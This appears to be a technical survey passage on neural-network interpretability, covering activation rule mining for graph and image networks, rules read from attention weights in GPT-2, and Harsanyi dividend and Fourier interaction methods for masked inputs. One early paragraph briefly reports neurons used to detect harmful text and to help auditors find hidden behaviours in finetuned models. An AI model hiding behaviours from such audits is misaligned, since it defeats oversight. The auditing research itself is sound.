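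Learned features are worth their drawbacks where there are no neurons, as in the residual stream, or where a concept is spread over too many neurons to list. A transcoder is the better choice for claims about what a layer does on all inputs, provided researchers check those claims against the original layer. Parameter decomposition suits researchers who want the same kind of unit for attention and MLP layers and have enough compute for the training.

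Monitoring and control need less explanation, and the choice for them depends mainly on the available data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a classifier is usually the better detector when labels are available. For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

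## Extracting activation rules

After choosing an output and a set of units, a researcher can look for rules that connect them. One way, called mining, is to record which units are on for many inputs and search for patterns. Its weakness, as in the two-neuron example, is that a unit can be on every time without affecting the output. The other way is to derive the rules from the weights, which shows what the network can compute but not how much of it matters on real inputs.

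Robert Andrews and colleagues published a survey of rule extraction in 1995. Some early methods extracted rules for individual hidden and output units, while others ignored the network's internals and produced rules linking inputs directly to outputs. Rules about sets of hidden units are hard to search for because a layer of just 20 units has about a million possible sets of active units. In 2018, Tran and d'Avila Garcez mined rules from deep belief networks, an older type of network, and got far too many to use. ExplaiNN (2021) and INSIDE-GNN (2022) both try to solve this by scoring each rule only on what the rules already chosen don't cover.

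### Mining a graph network

INSIDE-GNN works on graph neural networks, which classify graphs such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each node starts with a vector that encodes its type. In every layer, the network updates a node's vector by taking a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' vectors, multiplying the sum by a weight matrix and applying ReLU. After three layers, a node's vector depends on everything up to three edges away.

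Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, start by running a trained network on a set of graphs and recording one layer. They write 1 for each vector component above zero and 0 for the rest, with one row per node. Zero is a natural threshold after a ReLU, because a component at zero adds nothing to the next layer. (In most current language models, neurons can also be negative and still contribute, so this step would lose more there.)

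A rule then consists of a set of components and a class. A graph supports the rule if at least one of its nodes has all those components active and the network assigns the graph to that class. The other components can be on or off. The paper has a toy example with four graphs and six components, of which two matter here:

| Graph | Network's class | Nodes with component 1 active | Nodes with component 6 active |
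|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 4 |
| G2 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 5 |
| G3 | 0 | none | 2, 5 |
| G4 | 0 | none | 1, 3, 4 |

The rule "components 1 and 6 → class 1" is supported by G1, where both components are active in nodes 1 and 3, and by G2, where both are active in node 2. No node in G3 or G4 has both components active.

A rule's score depends on how surprising its activations are under a background model, a table of the probability that each component is active at each node. The initial table has the maximum entropy possible given how often each component is active overall and how many components each node activates. Each graph that supports the rule adds to its score the negative logarithm of the probabilities of the rule's components at one matching node. If several nodes match, the method uses the one with the highest value.

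In the toy example, the background model gives components 1 and 6 probabilities of 0.72 and 0.34 at the matching node in G1, and 0.99 and 0.47 in G2. With logarithms in base 2, the information content is

−log₂ 0.72 − log₂ 0.34 − log₂ 0.99 − log₂ 0.47 ≈ 0.47 + 1.56 + 0.01 + 1.09 = 3.13 bits

(The probabilities don't fit the activations very well. Component 1 gets 0.99 at a node in G2, though only 5 of the 21 nodes activate it, so the paper's table may have its columns in the wrong order. The method is the same either way.)

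Long rules are harder to read, so the method divides by a description length, which is 0.6 times the number of components, plus 1. This rule has two components, so its description length is 0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2, and 3.13 / 2.2 ≈ 1.42. The method then subtracts the same quantity for graphs of the other class, with weights if the classes differ in size. No graph of class 0 matches the rule, so the score stays at 1.42.

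Once the method has picked the best rule, it sets the probabilities of that rule's components to 1 at every node that matches. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the same rule would now score 0. Near-duplicates also lose most of their score. For example, adding component 2 to the rule gives a longer rule that only G1 supports, and the update lowers its score from about 1.0 to about 0.3. The search then repeats until it has enough rules or the best remaining score is too low.

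This avoids redundant rules well, but it can leave redundant components within a rule. Component 1 is active in both graphs of class 1 and in neither graph of class 0, so it separates the classes by itself. Component 6 is active in all four graphs, so it doesn't help separate them. Yet "component 1 → class 1" scores only 0.49 / 1.6 ≈ 0.31, well below the 1.42 of the longer rule, because component 6 makes the pattern more surprising. By design, the search algorithm extends a rule with any component that leaves the set of supporting graphs unchanged. That is sensible for describing the data compactly, but someone looking for causes would want to drop every component that isn't needed.

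### What the mined rules capture

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues applied the method to networks with three layers and 20 components per layer, trained on one synthetic and five molecular datasets. The method took from three minutes to 2.5 days and returned 20 to 60 rules per network. The researchers then counted how many nodes in each graph matched each rule and trained a decision tree on these counts to predict the network's output. The tree's predictions matched the network's output on 98% of test graphs in the synthetic dataset and on 86 to 96% in the molecular datasets.

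So the rules contain most of the information needed to predict the decision. A successful probe provides the same kind of evidence, and a rule made of idle units like h2 would also pass this test.

The rules can also be translated into properties of the graphs. Each synthetic graph contains either a ring of five nodes or a "house", a square with a triangle on top. One rule with six components matched 474 graphs that the network classified as houses and only 16 that it classified as rings. The matching nodes were not part of a triangle and had two neighbours, one of which was. This describes the two nodes at the bottom of the house. The miner found them without being given their position, but the rule only shows where the six components are active, not how the network uses them.

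The researchers did intervene on the input. For each graph, they removed the part where a rule was active and checked whether the network's decision changed. They call the share of changed decisions "fidelity", although it is closer to necessity. When they removed only five edges per graph, the decision changed for 92% of the synthetic graphs and 63% of the molecules in a dataset on mutations. The best rival results at that size were 52% and 31%. On two other datasets, about HIV and proteins, the figures for INSIDE-GNN were only 6% and 9%.

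These comparisons favour INSIDE-GNN somewhat, because the researchers chose the rule and mask that gave the highest fidelity. With no limit on size, the masks chosen this way covered more than 98% of the synthetic graphs, which explains very little. A more basic problem is that deleting part of the input changes every component that depends on that part, including components outside the rule. The test can therefore show that the floor of the house matters to the network, but not that it matters through these six components.

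### Rules between layers

ExplaiNN mines rules X → Y, where X and Y are sets of units in different layers of an image classifier. Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), who introduced it in *What’s in the Box?*, select the rules by minimum description length. Under this principle, the best set of rules is the one that minimises

bits to write down the rules + bits to write down the activations, given the rules

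Suppose a neuron y is active on 100 of 1,000 images. Without any rules, specifying those images takes about 464 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 100 images from 1,000. Suppose another neuron x is also active on 100 images, and y is active on 90 of them. With the rule x → y, we specify which 90 of x's 100 images have y active (about 44 bits) and which images account for the other 10 cases (about 78 bits). This takes 122 bits instead of 464, so the rule shortens the total description if it takes fewer than 342 bits to write down. A second rule that predicts the same activations of y would save almost nothing, so it would be left out.

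Activations are noisy, so ExplaiNN also chooses how many of the units in X must be active for a rule to apply. The rule joins the units with "and" if all of them must be active, or with "or" if one is enough. Class labels need the "or" form because each image has only one label. In tests on artificial data with planted rules, the method recovered most of the rules and added no redundant ones, even with 10% of the entries flipped at random.

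Fischer and colleagues then mined VGG-S, a network trained on the photographs in ImageNet, for rules, starting from the class labels and working backwards. One rule links seven dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five neurons in the last hidden layer. An image synthesised to activate all five neurons shows the flat face that these breeds share, while images for the individual neurons show little that is recognisable. Other rules separate neurons shared by huskies and malamutes from neurons specific to either breed. The researchers also chained rules from layer to layer to trace a class such as "totem pole" back to filters that respond to vertical structures.

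The search for these rules runs from the output towards the input, so X is a set of class labels and Y is a set of neurons in the layer before. The example rule means that when the label is "pug", these five neurons are usually active. Causation in the network runs against the rule's arrow, from the neurons to the label, so a chain of such rules shows co-activations rather than a flow of information.

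Unlike the graph miners, Fischer and colleagues intervened on the network's internals. For each class, they zeroed the weights leading to it from the neurons in the last hidden layer that the rules linked to that class. As a baseline, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen weights leading to the same class. For every class, accuracy fell much further when they zeroed the weights selected by the rules than when they zeroed random ones, in most cases to 0%. The network often predicted a similar class instead, such as "dumbbell" for "barbell" or "monastery" for "palace".

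This is good evidence that the neurons, as a group, are necessary for the network to choose the class. It doesn't show that each neuron is necessary, since some could contribute nothing without changing the result. The random baseline is also rather weak, because a randomly chosen neuron is often inactive on images of the class, and zeroing the weight from an inactive neuron changes nothing. A stronger baseline would use neurons that are just as active on images of the class but appear in none of its rules. The rules between hidden layers, and therefore the traces that depend on them, were not tested this way.

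Fischer and colleagues also compared VGG-S with a version fine-tuned on photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The neurons in the flower rules produced almost the same synthesised shapes in both networks, though the colours were less intense in the original. Some of the shapes still had eyes or beaks. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly rerouted existing features instead of creating new ones. This conclusion is plausible, but it is based on how the pictures look.

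### Newer rules for graph networks

*ActiMine-GNN*, which Raj and Mileo presented at a workshop in October 2025, speeds up mining by replacing INSIDE-GNN's repeated search with a standard algorithm for finding items that often occur together. The algorithm was designed for data such as shopping baskets. Here, each node is a basket and its active components are the items. The method keeps up to 100 frequent patterns per layer that are more common in one class than in the whole dataset. A decision tree with at most four levels then turns them into rules, such as "if patterns 13 and 27 each occur at one or more nodes, the graph contains a ring".

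To test a rule, Raj and Mileo keep only the nodes it selects and check whether the network's decision stays the same. They also call this fidelity, but it measures whether the selected nodes are sufficient, which is nearly the opposite of what the word means for INSIDE-GNN. ActiMine-GNN scored 94% on the synthetic rings and houses, 91% on the HIV dataset and 88% on a dataset about whether molecules cross from the blood into the brain, while keeping only 15 to 18% of the nodes.

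The paper also claims that the nodes are necessary, citing low "infidelity" scores of 6 to 12%. But it defines infidelity as 100% minus fidelity, so these scores add no information beyond the fidelity scores. Testing necessity would require deleting the nodes and reporting how often the decision changes. The paper describes one such deletion, in which removing a single node from a ring leaves a path, and the network then classifies the graph as "house". The graph contains no house, so the network seems to have defaulted to its only other class. The change does not show whether the node was part of a ring detector or whether its removal just disrupted the network.

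The version of a rule that people see may predict the network's decisions poorly even when the original rule predicts them well. A chemist can't interpret a component's number, so rule-based methods usually end by drawing an example subgraph for each concept in a rule. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogicXGNN*, found that earlier methods measured their accuracy before this step. They tested two of these methods, GLGExplainer and GraphTrail (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, *GRAPHTRAIL*), by applying the drawn rules to real graphs. They counted a rule set as correct only if a graph satisfied exactly one class's rule and the network had predicted that class.

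| Dataset | GLGExplainer, before → after drawing | GraphTrail, before → after drawing | LogicXGNN, after drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 58% → 31% | 85% → 80% | 83% |
| Blood–brain barrier | 53% → no rules | 97% → 50% | 85% |
| Mutagenicity | 62% → 39% | 74% → 66% | 81% |
| Cancer activity (NCI1) | 58% → 10% | 69% → 60% | 74% |
| Film networks (IMDB) | 54% → 0% | 67% → 35% | 74% |

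The drop from 97% to 50% is the most striking. GraphTrail gives a rule for only one of the two classes, and on this dataset its rule used subgraphs that no real molecule contains. The rule therefore never applied, and every molecule went to the other class by default. Because the score weights the two classes equally, it was exactly 50%.

Some of this is due to a programming error. Geng and colleagues traced GraphTrail's impossible molecules to a function that attaches atom labels to the wrong nodes. A comment in GraphTrail's own code marks the function as incorrect. The 97% may therefore be a fair measure of the underlying rules, and a corrected program might lose less. GLGExplainer's low scores have a different cause. Its rules often apply to both classes or to neither, and it was already barely better than chance on most of these datasets. Still, users receive the drawn explanation, so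 it makes sense to test it.

LogicXGNN avoids the problem by building its conditions from neighbourhoods that occur in the training data. Each condition specifies the exact shape of the neighbourhood around a node and which important components are above a threshold there. One decision tree joins these conditions into rules, and other trees translate each condition into statements about node types, for example that the central atom must be carbon. On larger social-network datasets, where the earlier methods ran out of time, its rules matched the network on 87%, 65% and 60% of graphs. The 60% result is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

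Geng and colleagues also report that their rules recover the true logic of the synthetic shapes dataset, in which a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains two out of three shapes. This is limited evidence about the network, which classified only about 80% of these graphs correctly and so departs from the true logic on the rest. All the percentages in the table measure agreement between predictions, and rules can match a network's predictions while using different units or reasons.

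### Rules read from attention weights

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive rules from the model's weights instead. They study single attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. At each position t in a text, a head assigns an attention weight a(t, i) to every position i up to and including t, and these weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies the vector x_i at each position by a matrix W_V and averages the results, weighted by attention.

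The researchers describe the head's input and its output with features from sparse autoencoders. Write d_k for the direction of input feature k, f_k(x_i) for its activation at position i, and u for the vector that reads off one output feature. Leaving out the autoencoder's error term, the activation of the output feature at position t is

ReLU( sum over i and k of a(t, i) · f_k(x_i) · value score(k) )

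value score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

The value score measures how much input feature k pushes the output feature up or down once the head attends to it. How much the head attends to a position depends on pairs of features, one at the current position (the query, q) and one at the position attended to (the key, k):

a(t, i) is proportional to exp( sum over q and k of f_q(x_t) · f_k(x_i) · attention score(q, k) )

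attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

W_Q and W_K are two more of the head's weight matrices. Both scores depend only on weights and feature directions, so computing them doesn't require running the model.

If both scores are positive, the pair gives a skip-gram rule, written [k] … [q] → u, which means that the output feature u becomes active when k occurs earlier in the text and q occurs at the current position. For one feature in the first layer, the strongest key is "If", with a value score of 0.139, and the strongest query for that key is "then", with an attention score of 0.132. Consistent with the rule, the feature is active at "then" in sentences that begin with "If".

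An absence rule involves a distractor, a second key that draws more attention than the first but has a negative value score. Another feature in the first layer is active at "com" in web addresses, where it comes after "://". The key "://" has a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079. The key "twitter" has a value score of −0.007 and an attention score of 0.097, so the feature is active for web addresses except those that contain "twitter".

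The negative value score is tiny, and most of the suppression comes from the competition for attention. Suppose "://" has an attention weight of 0.5 and all features have an activation of 1. The sum is 0.5 × 0.119 ≈ 0.060. If "twitter" takes half of that attention, the sum becomes 0.25 × 0.119 − 0.25 × 0.007 ≈ 0.028, less than half as much. Someone who looks only at the texts that activate the feature most would see a list of web addresses and probably not notice that the Twitter ones are missing.

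In a counting rule, a feature's activation depends on how many times a word occurs. Suppose each occurrence of the word gets as much attention as the rest of the text combined. One occurrence then gets 1/2 of the attention, two get 2/3 and three get 3/4, so a feature that the word promotes becomes more active with every repetition. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that behaves this way for the word "games", but they give only a few such examples.

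### How well the attention rules fit

The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 600 million possible query-key pairs. Friedman and colleagues cut this to 10,000 by taking the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They ranked these pairs either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient. The gradient estimates, from a small sample of text, how much the output feature would change if only that interaction became slightly stronger or weaker.

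Friedman and colleagues then sampled 100 output features from each head and used the skip-gram rules to predict whether a feature would be active at a given point in a text. Around 100 rules, joined by "or", were enough to describe a majority of the features well. Ranking by gradient found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but also produced more false alarms. The rules fit less well in later layers, where more of them were needed. They suggest this may be because the input features are less suitable units there.

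The test is fairly easy because it compares the texts where a feature is most active with random texts where it is inactive, and random texts rarely contain anything similar to the pattern. A rule for "If … then" that also fired on "When … then" would lose hardly any points. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test is lenient about false alarms. The rules can also be long, and a list of 100 alternatives is a lot to read for one feature of one head.

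The paper's estimates of how common absence rules are differ, from over a quarter of first-layer features in the abstract to over a third in the introduction and a majority of features in the results section. Part of the difference may be that the share grows in later layers. All these figures are computed from the weights and count a feature if its strongest pair has a distractor, even if the distractor never matters in practice. In real text, 5 to 25% of passages that match a skip-gram rule also contain its distractor, and the output feature is less active in those passages on average.

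To check that the distractor is responsible, the researchers put one to four copies of the distracting word in front of passages that activate the feature. The activation fell further with each copy. This experiment intervenes only on the input and covers only the first layer. Any added word also shifts the position of every other word and takes some attention, so the result would be more convincing if compared with the same test using a neutral word.

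### What each kind of rule establishes

A weight-based rule describes a real connection, but that connection may not matter. For the "If … then" feature, the second-best key is "Both", and its best queries are the fragment "én" and two features that only encode a position in the text. These pairs have positive scores, so they count as rules, but it's hard to believe they explain much of what the feature does on ordinary text. Ranking by gradient helps because it accounts for what the model does on real passages.

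The rules are also incomplete. They treat each pair of features separately, although the attention weight depends on the sum over all pairs, so a strong match between "If" and "then" could be cancelled if the two words are too far apart. They also require the feature that attracts attention to be the one that carries the content, which fails for a head that attends to the previous word whatever it is. They leave out the autoencoder's error, and in later layers, a description in terms of words must also leave out the MLP layers in between. Finally, the rules cover only what activates a feature of one head, not whether that feature affects the model's answer.

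Mined rules, by contrast, describe activation patterns that occur in practice, and they often link these patterns to the network's final decision. But every link is only known to be an association until someone changes the units' activations and checks the effect. INSIDE-GNN, ActiMine-GNN and LogicXGNN do not take this step.

The step would take little computation for small networks. For example, the rule for the floor of the house has six components. On a graph that the network classifies as a house, a researcher could set one component to zero at every node that matches the rule, recompute the later layers and check whether the score for "house" falls. A component that never makes a difference is a candidate for removal from the rule. On a graph with a ring, the researcher could set all six components to the values they usually have in houses and check whether the decision changes.

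Because some components may be redundant, the researcher would also have to switch them off in combination. Six components have 64 combinations of on and off, which are easy to test. The main rule for rings has ten components, which gives 1,024 combinations, and a rule with 30 would have more than a billion.

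## Measuring interactions between parts of the input

Switching components on and off in every combination shows which of them depend on one another. Researchers can do the same with the input by hiding some words of a sentence (or patches of an image) and running the network on the rest. This method doesn't require access to the network's internals, so it also works on models that researchers can only query. The results are causal because hiding a word is an intervention, but they only show which combinations of words the output depends on.

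### Dividends and Shapley values

Suppose a network scores how positive a phrase is, and write v(S) for its score when only the words in the set S are visible. The other words are masked, meaning that a neutral placeholder stands in for them. For "not bad", the scores might be:

| Visible words | Score v | Dividend w |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "bad" | −2 | −2 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1.5 | 4 |

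The last column is the Harsanyi dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced to study coalitions of players in games. Its definition is

w(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

where |S| is the number of words in S. For two words, this is the interaction formula from the four tiny networks: 1.5 − (−0.5) − (−2) + 0 = 4. For three words, it takes the score with all three visible, subtracts the scores of the three pairs, adds back the scores of the three single words and subtracts the score with nothing visible. What remains is the effect that needs all three words at once.

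Popular explanation tools give only one number per word, often the Shapley value. This is the average change in the score when the word becomes visible, over all the orders in which the words could appear. If "bad" appears first, the score falls by 2. If it appears after "not", the score rises by 2, from −0.5 to 1.5. "Bad" therefore has a Shapley value of 0, and "not" has a value of 1.5. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that "bad" is irrelevant, although masking it turns a positive score into a negative one.

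This happens because a Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the words in it, so "bad" gets its own −2 plus half of 4. Interaction indices, such as the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index, also assign values to pairs or larger groups, but they still redistribute dividends, each by a different formula. Two indices can therefore give the same pair of words different values, even when both are computed from the same network scores.

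### A network as a graph of AND patterns

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) claims that dividends reveal the logic behind a network's output. It arranges the dividends in a graph with three layers. The bottom layer has a node for each word, which is on if the word is visible. The middle layer has a node for each set of words, which is on only if all its words are visible. The top node adds up the dividends of all the sets that are on. In "sit down and take it easy", for example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" form a set whose dividend pushes the output towards the meaning "calm down". Masking any of these three words removes that dividend from the sum.

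They prove that a graph with all 2^n sets exactly reproduces the network's output on all 2^n masked versions of an input with n parts. They report that most dividends are close to zero, so about 10 to 100 patterns are enough to approximate the output for most networks. They call the result a sparse causal graph. They tested fairly small networks that classify text, images and tables.

In networks trained on artificial functions with known AND and OR rules, the strongest patterns had an average overlap of 0.97 to 0.98 out of 1 with the true ones, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for the Shapley interaction index. The graphs also helped explain mistakes. In one sentence whose grammar a network misjudged, the correct phrase "she was" counted against the sentence.

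### What the exact match proves

The exact match holds for any function, because the graph is built from the bottom up and each dividend is the correction that makes the sum right at that point. In "not bad", the two single words contribute −0.5 and −2, which add up to −2.5, but the network's score is 1.5, so the pair must contribute 4. An input with ten words has 1,024 masked versions and 1,024 dividends. If we replaced the network's scores for these versions with random numbers, the graph would match those just as well.

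So it doesn't follow that the match "guarantees that the causal graph encodes the same logic" as the network, contrary to what Ren, Li and colleagues write. They report errors of around 10⁻¹¹ for their method on two of their datasets, while the best rival's errors are above 30. Their method's errors come only from rounding, since the algebra leaves no other source.

Sparsity, by contrast, is not guaranteed. The random list would need about 1,024 patterns, so finding that a network needs only 50 is informative. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each sentence as the parts. They counted a pattern as salient if its dividend was more than 5% of the largest one. On average, 29 to 51 of the 1,024 patterns were salient,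 which is a small share but still amounts to three to five numbers per word.

They also prove that the number of salient patterns must stay small if three conditions hold: patterns above a certain size have no effect, the average score rises as more words become visible, and it does not fall too quickly as words disappear. The second condition held for 85 to 90% of the sentences. The remaining sentences had more salient patterns, 43 to 80 on average, but still a small share of the 1,024 possible. The theoretical limit is loose, at roughly 180 to 290 patterns for the three models.

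Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge cases where sparsity fails. One is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, where every digit matters in combination with all the others. Another is when the output contains random noise. A ten-word dividend adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so independent errors in those scores produce an error about 32 times as large in the dividend.

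A common way to show sparsity is to sort the dividends by size and plot them. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) does this for language models, pooling the dividends from 20 inputs per setting and dividing them all by the largest. This is weak evidence of sparsity, because one input with an extreme dividend would make the patterns of the other 19 look negligible. A better test is to delete the weak patterns and check whether the rest still predict the output. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% or 5% of patterns very closely approximate a language model's outputs on all masked versions of a prompt.

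### OR patterns

Some simple rules look complicated when written with AND patterns. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The girl is happy and excited", where either adjective is enough to make the sentence positive. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one adjective is visible and 0 otherwise. The dividends are 1 for "happy", 1 for "excited" and −1 for the pair. With ten such interchangeable words, all 1,023 non-empty sets of them would have a dividend of 1 or −1.

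The remedy is to add OR patterns, which are on if at least one of their words is visible. For each masked input, the method splits the network's score into two parts:

v_and = v/2 + γ

v_or = v/2 − γ

It computes ordinary dividends from the first part. From the second, it computes

w_or(S) = −(sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v_or(all words except those in T))

It then searches for the values of γ, one per masked input, that minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the dividends. For "happy" and "excited", the best solution puts everything into v_or and leaves a single OR pattern with a value of 1.

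This gives shorter explanations, but there are now twice as many patterns as scores, so many different graphs match the network exactly. The method looks for a short one, so some of the sparsity comes from the search, but not all of it, because a random list would still need hundreds of patterns. Saying that a network "encodes an OR" therefore means only that an OR is part of the shortest description the search found.

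### Patterns that language models share

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, first applied the approach to a language model, OPT-1.3B. They explained the log-odds of the next word, log(p / (1 − p)). In a sentence that calls someone "a green hand", the pattern of "green" and "hand" should raise the score of "beginner". Shen and colleagues used the 50 to 200 strongest patterns to approximate the model's scores on masked sentences, and the fit usually improved as they added more patterns.

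In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (June 2026), Lou, Yan and colleagues examined whether different language models use the same patterns. They compared pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters on 20 prompts about finance and 20 from Wikipedia. For each prompt, they picked ten meaningful words, ran each model on all 1,024 versions of the prompt made by masking subsets of those words, and explained the score of a next token that both models ranked highly. They counted a pattern as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

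Only 2 to 22 patterns per prediction were shared, compared with 58 to 78 that were not. But the shared ones were stronger and usually involved fewer words. To measure how much of the score they explained, the researchers used the ratio

|sum of shared patterns| / (|sum of shared patterns| + |sum of other patterns|)

This was 61 to 77% for pairs of newer models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, and lower for older or weaker models like BERT-large and Falcon-7B. Lou, Yan and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on common patterns.

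The ratio can overstate the importance of the shared patterns, because it adds up the others before taking the absolute value. If the shared patterns sum to 3 and the others are 10 and −9, the ratio is 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%, even though the unshared patterns are much stronger. The researchers reply that patterns which cancel each other behave like noise. Some probably are noise, but cancellation can also be how the network gets the answer, as in "not bad", where dividends of −0.5 and −2 offset most of the 4.

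It's also unsurprising that shared patterns tend to be small. Ten words form only 45 pairs but 252 sets of five, so two models are more likely to agree on a pair by chance. To show convergence, the researchers would need to compare the overlap with the amount expected by chance, on many more than 40 prompts. They describe the work as preliminary.

### What a masked word becomes

A dividend depends on what replaces the masked words. Suppose a different placeholder for "not" changes the score of "bad" alone from −2 to −1 while the other scores stay the same. The dividend of the pair then drops from 4 to 3, and the Shapley value of "bad" rises from 0 to 0.5, even though the network and the sentence haven't changed.

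Shen and colleagues used the padding token that fills up short inputs as the placeholder, while other studies use a token for unknown words, a fixed vector, a blurred patch of an image or the average value in a dataset. Ren, Li and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best placeholder is an open problem. For tables of numbers, they start from the average and let an algorithm adjust it by at most a tenth of a standard deviation to make the graph sparser. They call this the safest way to get a simpler graph, since the match stays exact whatever the placeholder. But algebra guarantees that match, so it doesn't show whether a placeholder really represents a missing word. The limit on the adjustment is more reassuring, since it prevents the algorithm from choosing a very strange placeholder just to make the graph sparser.

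Masking also creates inputs that no one would write, such as "bad" surrounded by nine padding tokens, and the padding may distort the model's score. Ren, Gao and colleagues answer that real inputs are often partly hidden and that a well-trained network should handle them without losing most of its confidence. This argument is convincing for photographs, where objects often block one another, but less so for text. However, they also find that scores usually rise as words become visible, which suggests that the models don't respond to masked sentences at random.

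When only ten words are treated as parts, the rest of the prompt stays visible as a fixed background, which also affects the dividends. If "not" is in the background, the score is −0.5 with "bad" masked and 1.5 with it visible, so "bad" gets a dividend of +2 and looks like a positive word. This is correct for a sentence that always contains "not", but a reader who didn't know about the background would misunderstand it.

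### What the graph leaves out

The four tiny networks with neurons h1 and h2 have different mechanisms but identical graphs, each with one pattern whose value is 1, so masking the input would never distinguish them. The middle nodes of the graph are sets of words and needn't correspond to anything inside the network.

Ren, Li and colleagues say "causal" refers to the mathematical relation between a network's input and output, not to causes in the world that the data describe. That is fair, but it doesn't justify treating the patterns as the network's reasoning steps. Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute the sparsity of interactions to the task rather than to the architecture or the sparsity of internal features, which makes it even harder to infer anything about the network's internals from sparse interactions. They also say that interactions may not be the ultimate explanation of a network.

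Lou, Chen and colleagues give a model the question "Emily is the colleague of Caren, Emily works as a", with and without the premise that Caren is a teacher at a school. They make the stronger inference that changes in the interaction patterns when the premise is present reflect "in-context reasoning", except for changes that an irrelevant sentence could also cause. But a model that just copied the only job mentioned in the prompt would show similar changes, so telling copying from reasoning requires looking inside the model.

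### Finding interactions without trying every mask

Trying every mask takes about a million runs for 20 words and more than 10³⁰ for 100 words. Earlier methods needed fewer runs because they considered only pairs or triples, but they still had to list every pair or triple and could handle only about 20 parts. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, raised the limit to about 1,000 parts by assuming that few interactions matter and designing the masks to find the ones that do.

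SPEX replaces dividends with Fourier coefficients. Let f(S) be the model's output when the words in S are visible, and n the number of words. The coefficient of a set T is

F(T) = (1/2^n) · sum over all sets S of (−1)^(number of words in both S and T) · f(S)

For "not bad", the coefficient is (0 + 0.5 + 2 + 1.5) / 4 = 1 for the pair, −0.75 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Each coefficient is an average over all the masks, so random errors tend to cancel out. The dividend of a set S is the sum of the coefficients of S and all larger sets that contain it, multiplied by (−2)^|S|. For a set of five words, this multiplies errors by 32. Kang and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm that searched for dividends directly failed in practice because of this. Small dividends in the AND graphs may be unreliable for the same reason.

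The search works in three steps:

1. SPEX runs the model on 256 masks chosen so that every possible set of words falls into one of 256 bins. A small Fourier transform of the outputs gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
2. To find out which words that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with a chosen group of words switched from visible to masked or the reverse. The coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of its words. Testing 1,000 words one at a time would take 1,000 such repeats, but an error-correcting code from digital communications identifies a small set from about 50, even if some of the signs are wrong.
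3. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient from every bin it affects. Bins that held two large coefficients may now hold one, so the search can continue. Three independent ways of sorting sets into bins make this more likely to succeed.

The total number of runs is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n), or some 38,000 for 1,000 words.

Kang and colleagues tested the coefficients by using them to predict the model's output on 10,000 random masks per input, a test that can fail, unlike the exact match. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX did up to about 20% better than methods that give each word a single number. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the sentences that human annotators had marked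 as necessary for the answer.

However, a random mask hides about half the words. For a 300-word review, almost all the test masks leave between 125 and 175 words visible, so a good R² is weak evidence of accuracy when only two or three words are missing from the full text. Kang and colleagues partly address this with a second test, in which they mask the words that SPEX identifies as most influential and measure how much the output changes. On long inputs, masking these words changed the output more than masking the words chosen by the single-number methods.

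Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of model runs about tenfold for the same accuracy. They noticed that when a set of many words has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets usually do too. For the sets with the top coefficients, over 80% of the subsets one word smaller were also in the top group. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains boosted decision trees, a standard prediction method, to reproduce its outputs. The trees branch on one word and then on another, so they find interactions among many words by extending interactions among a few. An exact formula converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and about 200 of these keep nearly all the accuracy.

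Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier transform. A pure AND of three words has one nonzero dividend but eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for every subset. The trees benefit from the hierarchy whatever its source, but it is not good evidence that models build complex interactions out of simple ones.

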